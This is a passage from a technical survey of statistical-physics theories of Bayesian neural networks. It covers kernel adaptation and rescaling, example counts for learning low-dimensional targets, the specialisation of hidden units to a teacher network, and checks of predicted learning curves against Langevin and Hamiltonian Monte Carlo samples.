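Rubin, Fischer and colleagues use the P average misfits as order parameters instead of the kernel, and expand in the fluctuations around them. In mean-field scaling the outputs scatter by only about 1/√N, so the leading term is enough, but standard scaling also needs the next term. Their main test used 100 hidden units, 200 input dimensions and 80 training examples from an artificial two-class task that a linear function can solve. In mean-field scaling, the Gaussian process predicted individual outputs poorly, while the leading-order theory matched them for both linear and erf networks. In standard scaling, all the theories gave nearly the same outputs as the Gaussian process, so this test gives little evidence about which theory is better there.

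Lauditi and colleagues take N to infinity at fixed P, which makes the mean-field equations exact, and solve them numerically for several layers. Their algorithm adjusts a kernel and a matrix like A for every layer, and estimates the averages by importance sampling. They also include an adjustable adaptation strength, which multiplies the labels in the equations above. When this strength is zero, the theory reduces to the NNGP kernel.

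For a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, trained to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, the predicted test error followed the measured error as P grew. The adapted kernel gave a lower error than the fixed one except over a range of small P, where adapting to so few images led to overfitting. Mean-field scaling removes the scatter between posterior draws at large N, which alone would lower the error of a single network. The comparison is still fair because it includes the mean prediction of the Gaussian process as well as single draws from its posterior.

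The test on their deepest network, a five-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, was less demanding because they started the solver from the trained network's own kernels with noise added. The solver returned to those kernels, so they are a stable solution of the equations, but this doesn't show that the solver would have found them from the data alone.

| Theory | Scaling | Main approximation | What one solves for |
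|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel rescaling | Standard | The kernel keeps its shape | One number per layer |
| Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel | Finite width | Weighted sums are Gaussian | A P × P covariance per layer |
| Fischer and colleagues | Standard, with adjustable output size | Kernel fluctuations to leading order | Two P × P matrices per layer |
| Rubin, Fischer and colleagues | Standard to mean-field | Small fluctuations around the average misfits | P misfits |
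| Lauditi and colleagues | Mean-field | N goes to infinity before P | Two P × P matrices per layer |

### The activation decides how units represent classes

The density p(h) tells us more about individual units than the kernel does, because many different populations of units have the same C. For a single training input with label 1, K₀ = g = 1 and T₀ = 0, h remains Gaussian if the units are linear, and its variance rises from 1 to 1.62. With tanh units, C rises from 0.39 under the prior to 0.56, and p(h) has two peaks, near +1 and −1, because the units have split into two groups that respond to the input with opposite signs. Lauditi and colleagues also found clearly non-Gaussian densities in their trained networks, as their theory predicts.

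Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, study how populations of hidden units encode several classes. They make the output weights even smaller than in mean-field scaling, with a variance of order 1/N³, so that these weights settle on definite values. In linear networks the code is analog, and each unit responds to its own graded mixture of the classes. Saturating units give a redundant code, in which large groups of units respond to the same classes. With ReLU the code is sparse, and a few units carry most of the information about the classes.

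### When a rescaled kernel predicts the error just as well

The full equations take a lot of computation to solve. For 1,000 examples and five hidden layers, Lauditi and colleagues' equations have about five million unknowns. Rescaling theories, including the Wishart ansatz of Baglioni and colleagues, replace all these unknowns with a single number if the layers have equal width. Yet Rubin, Fischer and colleagues report that rescaling predicts the network's loss about as well as adaptive theories do, even in mean-field scaling, which it was not designed for.

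For a linear network with one hidden layer, the equation C⁻¹ = K⁻¹ − aaᵀ implies that Ca = QKa, where Q = 1/(1 − aᵀKa), so the adapted kernel C acts on a as the rescaled kernel QK does. The mean prediction depends on C only through Ca, so it equals the Gaussian process prediction at temperature T₀/Q. The rescaling theory gives the same formula with the same Q, so the two mean predictions agree. In the six-example network, adaptation triples one eigenvalue of the kernel and rescaling triples all six, but the labels have no component along the other five eigenvectors.

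The theories differ in the scatter they predict for the outputs. Rubin, Fischer and colleagues find that in mean-field scaling the output covariance adapts to directions relevant to the task, and that a rescaled kernel does not capture this adaptation. For linear networks, the discrepancy comes from fixing the kernel's scale u at one value. In the exact posterior u varies slightly, which at positive temperature adds scatter along a direction set by the labels. In mean-field scaling this contribution is of order 1/N, the same order as the rest of the output variance, so it is not negligible.

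With nonlinear units, the two kinds of theory can differ even in their mean predictions. *A Unified Approach to Feature Learning in Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Rubin, Ringel and colleagues, derives both from one large-deviation calculation and identifies feature learning that kernel adaptation captures and rescaling does not. The difference is clearest for targets that depend on only a few input directions. Suppose the target is a cubic polynomial of w*·x, where w* is a single unknown direction in d dimensions. Regression with a fully connected network's NNGP kernel needs about d³/6 examples to learn it, and rescaling the kernel can't reduce this power of d. If the first layer instead amplifies the direction w* by a factor D, the next kernel's eigenvalue for the cubic function grows by roughly D³. Rubin, Fischer and colleagues confirm that their adaptive theory predicts that the required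 number of examples P grows more slowly with d than it does with the NNGP kernel.

Rescaling is therefore reasonable for predicting the average error when the kernel's leading eigenfunctions already describe the target. It will fail when most of the gain comes from learning a few relevant directions. Neither results on the linear task of Rubin, Fischer and colleagues nor good agreement at small P can rule out that failure.

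### How many examples adaptation saves

Solving the kernel equations is often too hard to reveal how the required number of examples grows with d or N. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate only the powers. They begin with a simple bound. Let p₀ be the probability that a network drawn from the prior is already well aligned with the target, and let k be the mean squared error of prior networks on the training set. The likelihood factor is never above 1, and by Jensen's inequality its average over the prior is at least exp(−Pk/2T). The posterior probability of a well-aligned network is therefore at most p₀ exp(Pk/2T). Learning can succeed only if

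P ≥ (2T/k) ln(1/p₀), approximately

The next step is to find the most probable way for a random network to be aligned with the target. Consider one hidden layer with standard scaling and a target that is a cubic Hermite polynomial of w*·x, which has no linear part. A lazy network, whose hidden units keep their prior distribution, pays a cost ln(1/p₀) of order d³. Alternatively, M hidden units can align with w*. Each has d weights of size about 1/√d, so pointing them all along w* costs about d. The output weights must then produce the target from M units instead of N, which costs about N/M. The total is

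Md + N/M

and it is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it equals 2√(Nd). For d = 100 and N = 10,000, the best number of aligned units is 10 and the cost is about 2,000, compared with a million for the lazy network. If N grows in proportion to d, the required P grows like d instead of d³.

This is consistent with the result that, when P is proportional to d, a network can learn only a linear approximation to a random teacher. This target is easier to learn because it depends on only one direction, while the random teacher's output depends on a number of directions comparable to d.

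In experiments with erf networks, the threshold in P did grow in proportion to d, and the number of aligned units grew like √(N/d). Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel set the experimental threshold at an alignment of 0.1, far below the near-perfect alignment that the theory assumes. Their estimate also isn't a strict bound, because the inequality requires a lower limit on the cost and trying particular patterns of hidden units can only give an upper limit. The powers of d and N are more trustworthy than the constant factors.

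For two hidden layers of widths N₁ and N₂, the same reasoning compares three patterns:

| Pattern for a cubic target | Cost, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Both layers lazy | d³ |
| Lazy first layer, some second-layer units follow w*·x | (N₂d)^(1/2) |
| Some first-layer units follow w*·x, all second-layer units weakly follow the target | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) |

When both widths are proportional to d, the two adaptive patterns are about equally favorable, and the required P again grows like d. Measured alignment curves for different d coincided when plotted against P/d. Of the two patterns, only the last becomes less favorable as the first layer widens. Consistent with this, widening the first layer in the experiments moved the aligned units from the first layer to the second.

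The method has also been applied to softmax attention, the operation by which transformers combine the items in a sequence. For a cubic target, the required P is estimated to grow as the square root of the sequence length, instead of in proportion to it as for a lazy network, and experiments agreed with this estimate. For a ReLU network learning a parity task, the theory predicts that the number of aligned units stays fixed as width grows, which fits the sparse code that van Meegen and Sompolinsky describe. The bound can become uninformative in mean-field scaling or at very low temperature, where a network may fit its training set without learning the target.

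### Does infinite width make more targets learnable?

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that an infinitely wide network that adapts to the task learns no targets beyond those that networks of realistic size can learn, even though it has unlimited units to assign to the task. Here a target counts as learnable if some polynomial number of examples is enough. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1, with all strings equally likely. The activation must be bounded and must not change too steeply, conditions that tanh meets and ReLU does not.

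The central quantity is again how rare good networks are in the prior. In mean-field scaling, the probability that a prior network has mean squared error below ε falls like exp(−Ns), and Vaintrob and Hänni call s the reduced entropy. The bound above suggests why s is the right measure. In that bound, ln(1/p₀) is Ns and the temperature is T₀/N, so N cancels from their product and the bound on P depends on s but not on the width.

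The theorem concerns a family of targets, one for each d, and states that four conditions are equivalent, up to polynomial changes in accuracy, width and sample size:

- The infinitely wide network learns the targets from a number of examples polynomial in d.
- A network of polynomial width learns them from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes them to small error.
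- The reduced entropy is polynomial in d.

One direction of the proof shrinks the infinite network to a polynomial number of hidden units. It preserves each unit's response along the few directions that the data have shaped and replaces the rest with fresh noise from the prior. The smaller network closely matches the infinite one on every input, not only on average. The converse starts from a small network that computes the target and replaces each unit with many slightly noisy copies. The copies can fill a network of any width, and each adds a fixed amount to the entropy, so the reduced entropy cannot be large.

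Together with known limits on kernel methods, the theorem implies that adapting to the task can save far more examples than the reduction from d³ to d. Small networks can compute some parity functions, which depend on whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is odd or even, that a fixed kernel needs more than polynomially many examples to learn. The adaptive Bayesian network needs only polynomially many. The theorem does not distinguish between the two methods on the cubic target, because d³ is already polynomial.

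The result also concerns the exact posterior at a suitably chosen temperature. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that a practical training algorithm can reach that posterior. For some parity problems, the number of training steps may be a far greater obstacle than the number of examples.

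## When does the learner recover the hidden units of a target network?

A hidden layer can adapt to a task without any of its units matching a unit of the teacher. Specialisation, where each student unit aligns with a particular teacher unit, usually takes more examples and often begins with a jump. Physicists first studied it in networks with a few hidden units. Newer theories cover networks whose width N is proportional to the input dimension d, trained on P examples, with P proportional to d².

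### Committee machines

In a committee machine, N hidden units each vote +1 or −1, and the majority decides the output:

y = sign( Σᵢ sign(wᵢ·x) )

Suppose that N stays fixed while P and d go to infinity together. The order parameter is then an N × N matrix of overlaps between each student unit and each teacher unit, rather than the single overlap R of the perceptron. Renumbering the teacher's hidden units does not change its outputs, so the labels cannot determine which student unit should correspond to which teacher unit. With few examples, the student is in the symmetric phase, where all entries of the matrix are equal. It has learned something about the sum of the teacher's weight vectors but nothing about the differences between them.

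Above a critical value of P/d, the posterior splits into N! equivalent regions. In each region, every student unit has a large overlap with one particular teacher unit. Henry Schwarze and John Hertz described this transition for fully connected committee machines in 1993.

In the symmetric phase, a student that knows the sum of the teacher's weight vectors exactly, and nothing else, still gets about 21% of labels wrong when N is large. The total vote has correlation √(2/π), or 0.80, with the sum of the wᵢ·x, which gives an error of arccos(0.80)/π. After specialisation, according to *The committee machine*, the error of a large committee falls like 1.25 Nd/P. For labels of ±1, the error measure in that paper equals the fraction of labels that a single posterior draw gets wrong, so the constant is comparable to the perceptron's 0.625 and is twice as large at the same number of examples per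 weight.

The same paper extends the proof of the perceptron's replica formula to committee machines, but the proof depends on an unproved technical assumption. The paper also finds that, with many hidden units, the error of optimal learning falls towards zero as P/(Nd) grows, while the error of message passing stays high. No known efficient algorithm does better than message passing, so this is probably a hard region like the one for the binary perceptron.

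### Why quadratic networks never specialise

When the teacher is a wide random network and the number of examples is proportional to d, optimal learning reduces to linear regression. Cui and colleagues found in experiments that with about d² examples, neural networks begin to learn the whole target, while kernel methods learn only a quadratic approximation of it. They left calculating the optimal learning curve in this regime as an open problem.

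Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved it for the activation σ(z) = z². With all output weights equal, the teacher's output is

y = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ·x/√d)² = xᵀSx/d, with S = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

Each label is therefore a linear function of the entries of the d × d matrix S. The optimal error is the same as in a matrix-denoising problem, where the learner sees S plus a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise whose off-diagonal entries have variance t/d. If the labels have no noise and we scale the error to be 1 with no data, the result is

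ε = 2(P/d²)(N/d) t

1 − 2P/d² = (4π²t/3) ∫ ρ_t(y)³ dy

where ρ_t is the density of eigenvalues of the noisy matrix. The second equation determines t, which shrinks as P grows. If N is below d, a fraction 1 − N/d of the eigenvalues of S are zero. For small t these dominate the integral, and the right-hand side approaches (1 − N/d)². Setting the two sides equal shows that the error reaches zero at

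P = Nd − N²/2 for N ≤ d, and P = d²/2 for N ≥ d

To leading order, this is the number of independent entries in S. With d = 100 and N = 50, about 3,750 examples are enough, although the network has 5,000 hidden weights.

Even with zero error, the student has not found the teacher's hidden units. Replacing the N weight vectors with rotated combinations of one another changes neither S nor the Gaussian prior, so the posterior gives every such rotation the same probability, however many examples there are.

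There is also no hard region, because an algorithm by Maillard and colleagues that combines message passing with an optimal method for denoising matrices reaches the optimal error at every fixed P/d² and N/d. In their experiments with noiseless labels, one run of ordinary gradient descent from a random start had about twice the optimal error, as a posterior draw would, and averaging many runs came very close to the optimum.

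### What d² examples can teach

For other activations, Barbier and colleagues expand σ in Hermite polynomials:

σ(z) = Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ/ℓ!) He_ℓ(z), with He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, …

The teacher's output can be written as the sum of a linear function of the input, a quadratic one, a cubic one and so on. As in kernel regression, a number of examples proportional to d² is enough to learn the linear part and at least some of the quadratic part, but far too few to learn the coefficients of the cubic part separately. However, the coefficients of all the parts depend on the same Nd hidden weights, so a student that finds those weights also learns the cubic and higher parts.

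How much the learner gains from specialisation depends on the activation. If the output weights average zero, the linear part contributes 73% of the variance of a ReLU teacher's output, the quadratic part 23% and everything else only 3%. For tanh(2z), the linear part contributes 84% and the quadratic part nothing, so the learner cannot capture the remaining 16% without specialisation.

The central assumption of the theory is the Gaussian hypothesis. It states that on a new random input, the outputs of the teacher and of several posterior draws are jointly Gaussian, and that any two of these networks have the same covariance K*. The optimal error is then the variance of the teacher's output minus K*. For Gaussian variables with correlation R, the average of He_ℓ(u) He_ℓ(u′) is ℓ! R^ℓ, and this leads to

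K* = μ₁² + ½ μ₂² M + ⟨ a² ψ(R(a)) ⟩, with ψ(x) = Σ_{ℓ≥3} μ_ℓ² x^ℓ/ℓ!

The average is over the teacher's output weights a, which have mean square 1. R(a) is the overlap between a teacher unit with output weight a and the corresponding student unit. M measures how well the quadratic part of the student matches that of the teacher.

M has to be a separate order parameter because the quadratic part also depends on pairs of units that do not correspond. There are about N² such pairs, each with weight 1/N and an overlap of order 1/√d. Their total contribution to the quadratic term is of order N/d, which stays finite. Their contribution to the cubic term is at most of order N/d^(3/2), which vanishes.

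To complete the replica calculation, one must count the weight settings that give each value of M. The count is easy for a committee machine, where the overlaps involve a few vectors. Here M compares two d × d matrices, whose entries depend on each other in a complicated way. Barbier and colleagues replace the true distribution of these matrices with a simpler one that has the same average overlap and keeps the most important correlations. The count then requires the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral, an average over all relative rotations of two large matrices. Its value in this case is known from matrix denoising, the problem that also gives the learning curve for quadratic activations.

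### The jump to specialisation

With few examples, every R(a) is zero. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the teacher's hidden weights are Gaussian or ±1. In this phase, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. Above a critical P/d², some R(a) become positive, and the specialised phase begins.

The calculation is short for an activation without a quadratic part, if all output weights are 1 and the hidden weights are Gaussian. The overlap R is then the value that maximises

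−(P/Nd) ln( T + ψ(1) − ψ(R) ) + R + ln(1 − R)

and the error is ψ(1) − ψ(R). The first term increases as the student's predictions improve. The other two measure how few weight settings have overlap R, as in the perceptron. For small R they are about −R²/2, while ψ(R) is of order R³, so R = 0 is always a local maximum. The overlap therefore has to jump.

With tanh(2z) and T = 0.1, solving this gives an error of 0.103 until there are about 3.5 examples per hidden weight. R then jumps from 0 to 0.83, and the error falls to 0.055. For d = 200 and N = 100, the jump occurs at about 70,000 examples, a load of 700. At much larger P, the error approaches T Nd/P.

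If the output weights differ, the hidden units with the largest weights specialise first, because they affect the labels most. With two different sizes of output weight there are two transitions, and with a continuous distribution there are infinitely many. The optimal error is the same whether or not the student knows the output weights, because there are only N of them and about d² examples.

### Tests that start near the teacher

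Barbier and colleagues tested the predictions with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses the gradient of the log posterior to make long moves. In one test they used d = 150 and N = 75, with ReLU and tanh(2z) activations, and started the sampler near the teacher's weights. The measured errors followed the predicted curves. They also trained random-feature models with 33,750 fixed hidden units, about three times the number of weights in the network, and chose the penalty by cross-validation. These models had higher errors than the specialised network.

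The overlaps of units with different output weights also matched the theory in further tests with d = 200 and N = 100. In a direct check of the Gaussian hypothesis on a ReLU network with d = 300, the joint distribution of the outputs of the teacher and a posterior draw was close to the predicted Gaussian. Its moment generating function differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average.

Starting the sampler near the teacher's weights tests whether the posterior has a region around them with the predicted error and overlaps. It doesn't test whether this region has more total probability than the unspecialised one, which determines where the transition occurs. The sampler follows the specialised curve even at values of P where the theory gives the unspecialised region more probability. The test also can't show that a learner with no knowledge of the teacher would ever find the specialised region.

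The theory extends to inputs with correlated coordinates if the activation has no quadratic part. Its predictions then depend on the inputs only through the eigenvalues of their covariance. To test this on real images, Barbier and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 12 × 12 pixels, so d = 144, and labeled them with a random tanh(2z) teacher. The 60,000 training images limit P/d² to 2.9. The predicted errors agreed with sampling except at small P, where a few very large eigenvalues may explain the difference. This supports the theory for realistic inputs, but the labels came from a matched teacher, not from the digit classes.

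### Where samplers and Adam get stuck

From a random start, the same sampler soon reaches the error of the unspecialised solution and then stays there for a long time. When the output weights are all equal or take only a few values, the time to escape grows exponentially with d. This may not hold for Gaussian output weights. Barbier and colleagues found no evidence of hardness in that case, but they regard their tests as inconclusive. The extended version of Maillard and colleagues' message-passing algorithm also follows the unspecialised curve. It uses only the eigenvalue statistics of the quadratic part, so it ignores whether the hidden weights are Gaussian or ±1.

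Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, got stuck in a similar way. On ReLU teachers with equal output weights, its error levelled off at twice the optimal unspecialised error, which is the error of a single posterior draw in the unspecialised state. On tanh(2z) teachers, it levelled off near the optimal unspecialised error. In that case the unspecialised student is effectively a linear model, and a good optimiser can match the posterior mean in linear models.

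Students trained with Adam did better on the ReLU task when they were wider than the teacher. If ε is the error of the posterior mean in the unspecialised state, the average of s independent posterior draws has error (1 + 1/s)ε. A student with 500 units, learning from a teacher with 100, reached an error of about 1.2ε, which matches the average of five draws. Extra width thus moved Adam's error from 2ε towards ε, but Adam did not reach the specialised error in the training times that Barbier and colleagues could run.

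### Two and three hidden layers

With two hidden layers, the student can learn the product of the two weight matrices without learning either matrix, so a theory needs a separate overlap for the product. Barbier and colleagues' theory requires an activation with no constant or quadratic part, such as tanh, and predicts that the first layer specialises before the second or together with it. When sampling started near the teacher, at d = 200 with 100 units in each layer, the errors and the overlaps in both layers matched the predictions.

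From a random start, the sampler got stuck with the first layer specialised and the second not. This partial specialisation can occur even when all the final output weights are equal, because the second layer's random weights give the first-layer units different effects on the output, and the most influential units are easier to find. In the tests, Adam stopped at the unspecialised solution.

For three or more hidden layers, the theory covers only activations with no constant, linear or quadratic part, such as tanh(2z) minus its linear component. Without these parts, all the layers specialise at the same P, and later layers have smaller overlaps. Deeper teachers also need more examples per layer. The test with three hidden layers used only d = 50, and d = 30 for two points because the sampler did not move from its starting point in larger networks. The results agree with the theory, but this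 test is much weaker than those for shallow networks.

### Learning one unit at a time

Nguyen and Barbier study a single hidden layer in which some units matter far more than others. The squares of the output weights sum to 1, and the weights fall as a power law, aᵢ ∝ i^(−β). To find the overlap Rᵢ of one unit, treat the student's uncertainty about all the other units as extra label noise. The total noise is then T + ε, just as in Sollich's equation for Gaussian processes. The result is

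ε = Σᵢ aᵢ² [ ψ(1) − ψ(Rᵢ) ]

where Rᵢ maximises sᵢ ψ(R) + R + ln(1 − R), with sᵢ = (P/d) aᵢ²/(T + ε)

If the activation has no quadratic part and P is much larger than d, the student learns nothing about unit i until the signal-to-noise ratio sᵢ passes a threshold. For tanh(2z) the threshold is about 19.3, where Rᵢ jumps from 0 to about 0.75. As P grows, the units cross the threshold one after another, so the learning curve falls in small steps.

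Let N_c be the number of units above the threshold. Each of them contributes an error of order d/P, and each unit below it contributes ψ(1)aᵢ². If β is above ½, setting sᵢ equal to the threshold shows that

N_c ∝ (P/d)^(1/(2β))

as long as N_c is below N. The units that remain unlearned then contribute an error of order N_c^(1−2β), which is the same order as N_c d/P, the contribution from the learned ones. The total error therefore falls like P^(1/(2β) − 1). Once P is well above N^(2β) d, the student has found every unit, and the error falls like 1/P.

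For β = 1, the error first falls like 1/√P and later like 1/P. For example, for a tanh(2z) teacher with d = 200, N = 100 and T = 0.01, the equations give 21 learnable units at 40,000 examples (two per hidden weight). Learning all 100 units takes about 650,000 examples.

Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam on this teacher. With two examples per weight, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one of the teacher's full width, which used its extra units to fit noise. Students with widths near N_c followed both predicted power laws in P. When the student was narrower than the best width, its error scaled roughly as width to the power −(2β − 1), because it learned one teacher unit per hidden unit and missed the rest. At large P, Adam failed to learn roughly 5% of the units, those with the smallest output weights, and the error fell more slowly than 1/P. This could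 come from a higher threshold for efficient algorithms or from the training settings, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

The theory thus gives a way to choose a student's width from the number of examples, if β is known. The sampling evidence is again limited, because the sampler started with the first N_c units at the teacher's values. Sampling therefore confirmed the predicted overlaps and errors but not N_c itself. The Adam experiments are better evidence for N_c, since those students started with no information about the teacher.

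A second hidden layer changes the power law. For activations without constant, linear or quadratic parts, Nguyen and Barbier find that the student learns nothing until P is of order N₁d, where N₁ is the width of the first layer. Neither layer can be learned without the other, so the student learns the first layer and the most important units of the second together, in one jump. For larger P, the error falls like N₁d/P whatever the output weights are, because the data needed to learn the whole first layer affects the error more than the gradual gains from the second.

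### Which formulas are exact

Quadratic parts of the activation make the theory harder because they introduce the matrix integral. With two hidden layers, linear parts also introduce it.

| Theory | Hidden layers | Activation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillard and colleagues | 1 | z² | A later rigorous result covers Gaussian weights |
| Barbier and colleagues | 1 | No quadratic part, such as tanh | Conjectured exact, with a partial proof in a special case |
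| Barbier and colleagues | 1 | With a quadratic part, such as ReLU | May be approximate |
| Barbier and colleagues | 2 | No constant or quadratic part, such as tanh | May be approximate |
| Barbier and colleagues | Any number | No constant, linear or quadratic part | Conjectured exact |
| Nguyen and Barbier | 1 | No quadratic part | Heuristic, but agrees with the replica formula where both apply |
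| Nguyen and Barbier | 2 | No constant, linear or quadratic part | Follows from an adapted replica formula, itself unproved |

The fixed-point equations of Nguyen and Barbier can have several solutions, for example when all output weights are equal and the activation is purely cubic. When there are several, Nguyen and Barbier choose the one that maximises an expression modelled on the replica formula. They call this expression an educated guess.

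For purely quadratic activations, an exact solution provides a check on the matrix-integral theory of Barbier and colleagues. The exact solution never specialises, but when N is below about d, their equations appear to favour a specialised solution. The free energies of the two solutions differ by at most about 1%, and the integrals are hard to evaluate numerically when N/d is small. The discrepancy could therefore come from numerical error or from a flaw in the approximation, and Barbier and colleagues do not claim to know which.

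## How closely do predicted curves match sampled networks across depths, datasets and activations?

The theories that rescale or reweight the NNGP kernel have no constants to fit. Given a training set, an architecture, a prior and a temperature, they predict the average error, on any new example, of a network drawn from the posterior. To check a prediction, researchers need the same average for a finite network. This average is an integral over hundreds of thousands of weights, so they estimate it by sampling weights from the posterior and averaging the resulting errors.

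### Drawing networks from the posterior

Most of the tests use Langevin Monte Carlo, which is gradient descent with noise added at every step:

θ_new = θ − η ∇[ E(θ) − T ln p(θ) ] + √(2Tη) ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, redrawn at each step. The gradient pulls the weights toward settings that fit the labels and that the prior favours, while the noise keeps them moving. If η is very small and the run is long enough, the weights spend time near each setting in proportion to its posterior probability.

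At any practical step size, the long-run distribution is slightly wrong. In the one-weight network from the first section, with T = 0.25 and four examples, the posterior variance is 1/17, or 0.0588. Langevin steps with η = 0.1 settle at a variance of 0.0747, which is 27% too high. With η = 0.001 the excess is only 0.2%, but the weight takes about 235 steps to lose most of its correlation with its earlier value, compared with two or three steps at η = 0.1.

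Hamiltonian Monte Carlo removes the step-size error. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is the quantity in square brackets above. The method gives the ball a random push, simulates its frictionless motion for many steps, and accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that exactly corrects for the finite step size. Long paths take the ball far from its starting point, so successive samples are less alike. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a widely used version, lengthens each path until it begins to double back.

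With either method, the early part of a run reflects the random starting weights and must be discarded. The remaining samples resemble their neighbours, so millions of them may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. Baglioni and colleagues estimate the statistical error by averaging samples in blocks and lengthening the blocks until the estimate stops growing. For a ReLU network with five hidden layers, this took blocks of about 500,000 Langevin steps, so a run of ten million steps contains only about 20 blocks. They also start two runs from different random weights and compare the scatter between the runs with the scatter within each, using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which is close to 1 when the runs agree. It was close to 1 for the five-layer network, and the two runs also agreed on the mean and spread of the outputs for individual test images.

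Sampling can work on deep networks, although many researchers used to doubt it because they expected the sampler to get trapped in bad local minima. One reason it can work is that the errors depend on the weights only through the network's outputs, which are far fewer than the weights. But checks on the sampler can't detect a region of weight settings that every run enters early and doesn't leave before the experiment ends.

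### Tests with one hidden layer

Li and Sompolinsky's guess for ReLU networks predicted the errors of sampled networks with about 100 training examples and a few hidden layers. Later tests mostly began with a single hidden layer, where the theory is better justified.

Pacelli and colleagues sampled erf networks that learned to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. For each point they averaged over 450 networks, taken 10,000 Langevin steps apart. The measured test errors followed the predicted curves, in which error rises with width when s = yᵀK⁻¹y/P is below 1 and falls with width when s is above 1.

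They also varied the prior on the output weights. At T = 0, a narrower prior leaves the mean prediction unchanged and shrinks the variance, so the error should fall at every width and stop depending on width. Both happened in networks trained on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and on 500 MNIST images. For deep ReLU networks, Pacelli and colleagues tested only the direction of such effects. At a load of 0.1, finite networks did better than the Gaussian process only on MNIST with fewer than three hidden layers, the cases where s is below 1.

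Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action*, ran the one-layer tests at positive temperature, which is stricter because the kernel's scale then affects the mean prediction as well as the variance. They took their error analysis from gauge theory simulations in particle physics, which have the same sampling problems. They increased N and P together at a load of 1/4 in one series of networks, and varied the width with 1,000 examples in another. The theory matched the sampled errors at all three temperatures, apart from small deviations in the narrowest networks, where a theory for large N should be least accurate.

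On MNIST, lowering the temperature always reduced the error. On CIFAR-10, the curves of error against width for T = 0.03 and T = 0.1 crossed, as the theory predicted, so the better temperature depended on the width. Narrowing the prior on the output weights again reduced both the error and its dependence on width, this time at T = 0.1.

### Deeper networks, two activations and three datasets

The Wishart ansatz extended the predictions to any depth, and Baglioni and colleagues tested them in 2026 on networks with up to about ten hidden layers of 200 units each. The training sets had up to 500 examples, for a maximum load of 2.5. The image tasks were to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST and cars from planes in CIFAR-10. The labels were 0 and 1, and all images were in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. The third dataset consisted of Gaussian inputs in 300 dimensions, labeled by a noiseless linear function.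 The student is a nonlinear network with the wrong prior for this target, so it isn't Bayes-optimal.

The temperature was 0.1. The prior weight variance was 1 for erf and 2 for ReLU, the value at which ReLU signals neither grow nor shrink with depth. Most of the plots show error against the number of hidden layers at a fixed P, so a reader has to combine several of them to get a learning curve in the strict sense (error against P).

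The Gaussian process became less accurate as depth and load increased, and on CIFAR-10 it often got even the shape of the curve wrong. The rescaled kernel followed the samples much more closely. To measure how much more closely, Baglioni and colleagues define

R² = 1 − Σ [ (theory − sampled)/sampled ]² / Σ [ (Gaussian process − sampled)/sampled ]²

where the sums run over the tested values of depth and P. A perfect theory has R² = 1, and one that does no better than the Gaussian process has R² = 0. Averaged over the three datasets, R² for the test error was 0.953 for erf and 0.970 for ReLU. For the training error it was 0.990 and 0.978.

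These numbers measure how much of the Gaussian process's error the theory removes, not percentage accuracy. If a sampled network has error 0.100, the Gaussian process predicts 0.200 and the theory predicts 0.110, then R² is 0.99, although the theory is off by 10%. If the Gaussian process instead predicts 0.105 and the theory 0.102, the theory is off by only 2%, but R² falls to 0.84. The deepest and most heavily loaded networks also affect R² most, because the Gaussian process's predictions are worst for them.

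Because R² uses squared errors, it makes the agreement look closer than unsquared errors would. An R² of 0.953 means that the theory's typical relative error is √0.047 times, or 22% of, the Gaussian process's. At an R² of 0.970, the theory's error is 17% of the Gaussian process's.

| Activation | Data | R², training error | R², test error | More than three layers at load 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
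| Erf | MNIST | 0.993 | 0.999 | Small discrepancies |
| Erf | CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.955 | Small discrepancies |
| Erf | Gaussian | about 0.995 | about 0.905 | Test error off by up to 5–8% |
| ReLU | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | about 0.97 on average | about 0.998 on average | Theory still predictive |
| ReLU | Gaussian | 0.992 | 0.914 | Theory gradually breaks down |

The entries marked "about" are derived from the averages over datasets. At lower loads, the theory was close to the samples at all depths for every combination in the table. The lowest R² for test error is for erf networks on Gaussian data, where the theory was never off by more than 8%. Since its typical error there was 31% of the Gaussian process's, the Gaussian process can't have been off by more than about 26% on average. A low R² can therefore mean that the Gaussian process's error was small, so there was little for the theory to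 explain.

In ReLU networks on Gaussian data, the theory's curve crosses the Gaussian process curve near three hidden layers at two of the loads, and the sampled networks' results cross it there too. A first-order correction in 1/N can also change sign with depth, because the first-order formula of Pacelli and colleagues is proportional to s − 1, and s changes with depth for ReLU. Baglioni and colleagues argue that such a correction could not produce the crossing, but they write it as Lα times a constant, which has the same sign at every depth. A better reason to distrust first-order corrections in these networks is that Lα reaches 25.

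Baglioni and colleagues also sampled erf networks on equally correlated inputs with equal labels, the example in which the ansatz is badly wrong in one direction. With 1,500 units per layer, 500 examples and a correlation of 0.5, the predicted errors still matched the sampled ones at the depths they tried. This supports their calculation that the ansatz's inaccuracy is harmless.

### Ten classes and convolutional networks

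FashionMNIST contains small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes, and is harder to classify than MNIST but easier than CIFAR-10. Baglioni and colleagues trained erf networks with one to five hidden layers of 250 units each on 500 of these images, using all ten classes. With squared error, training and test errors fell with depth, and the predicted test error was always within 5% of the sampled one.

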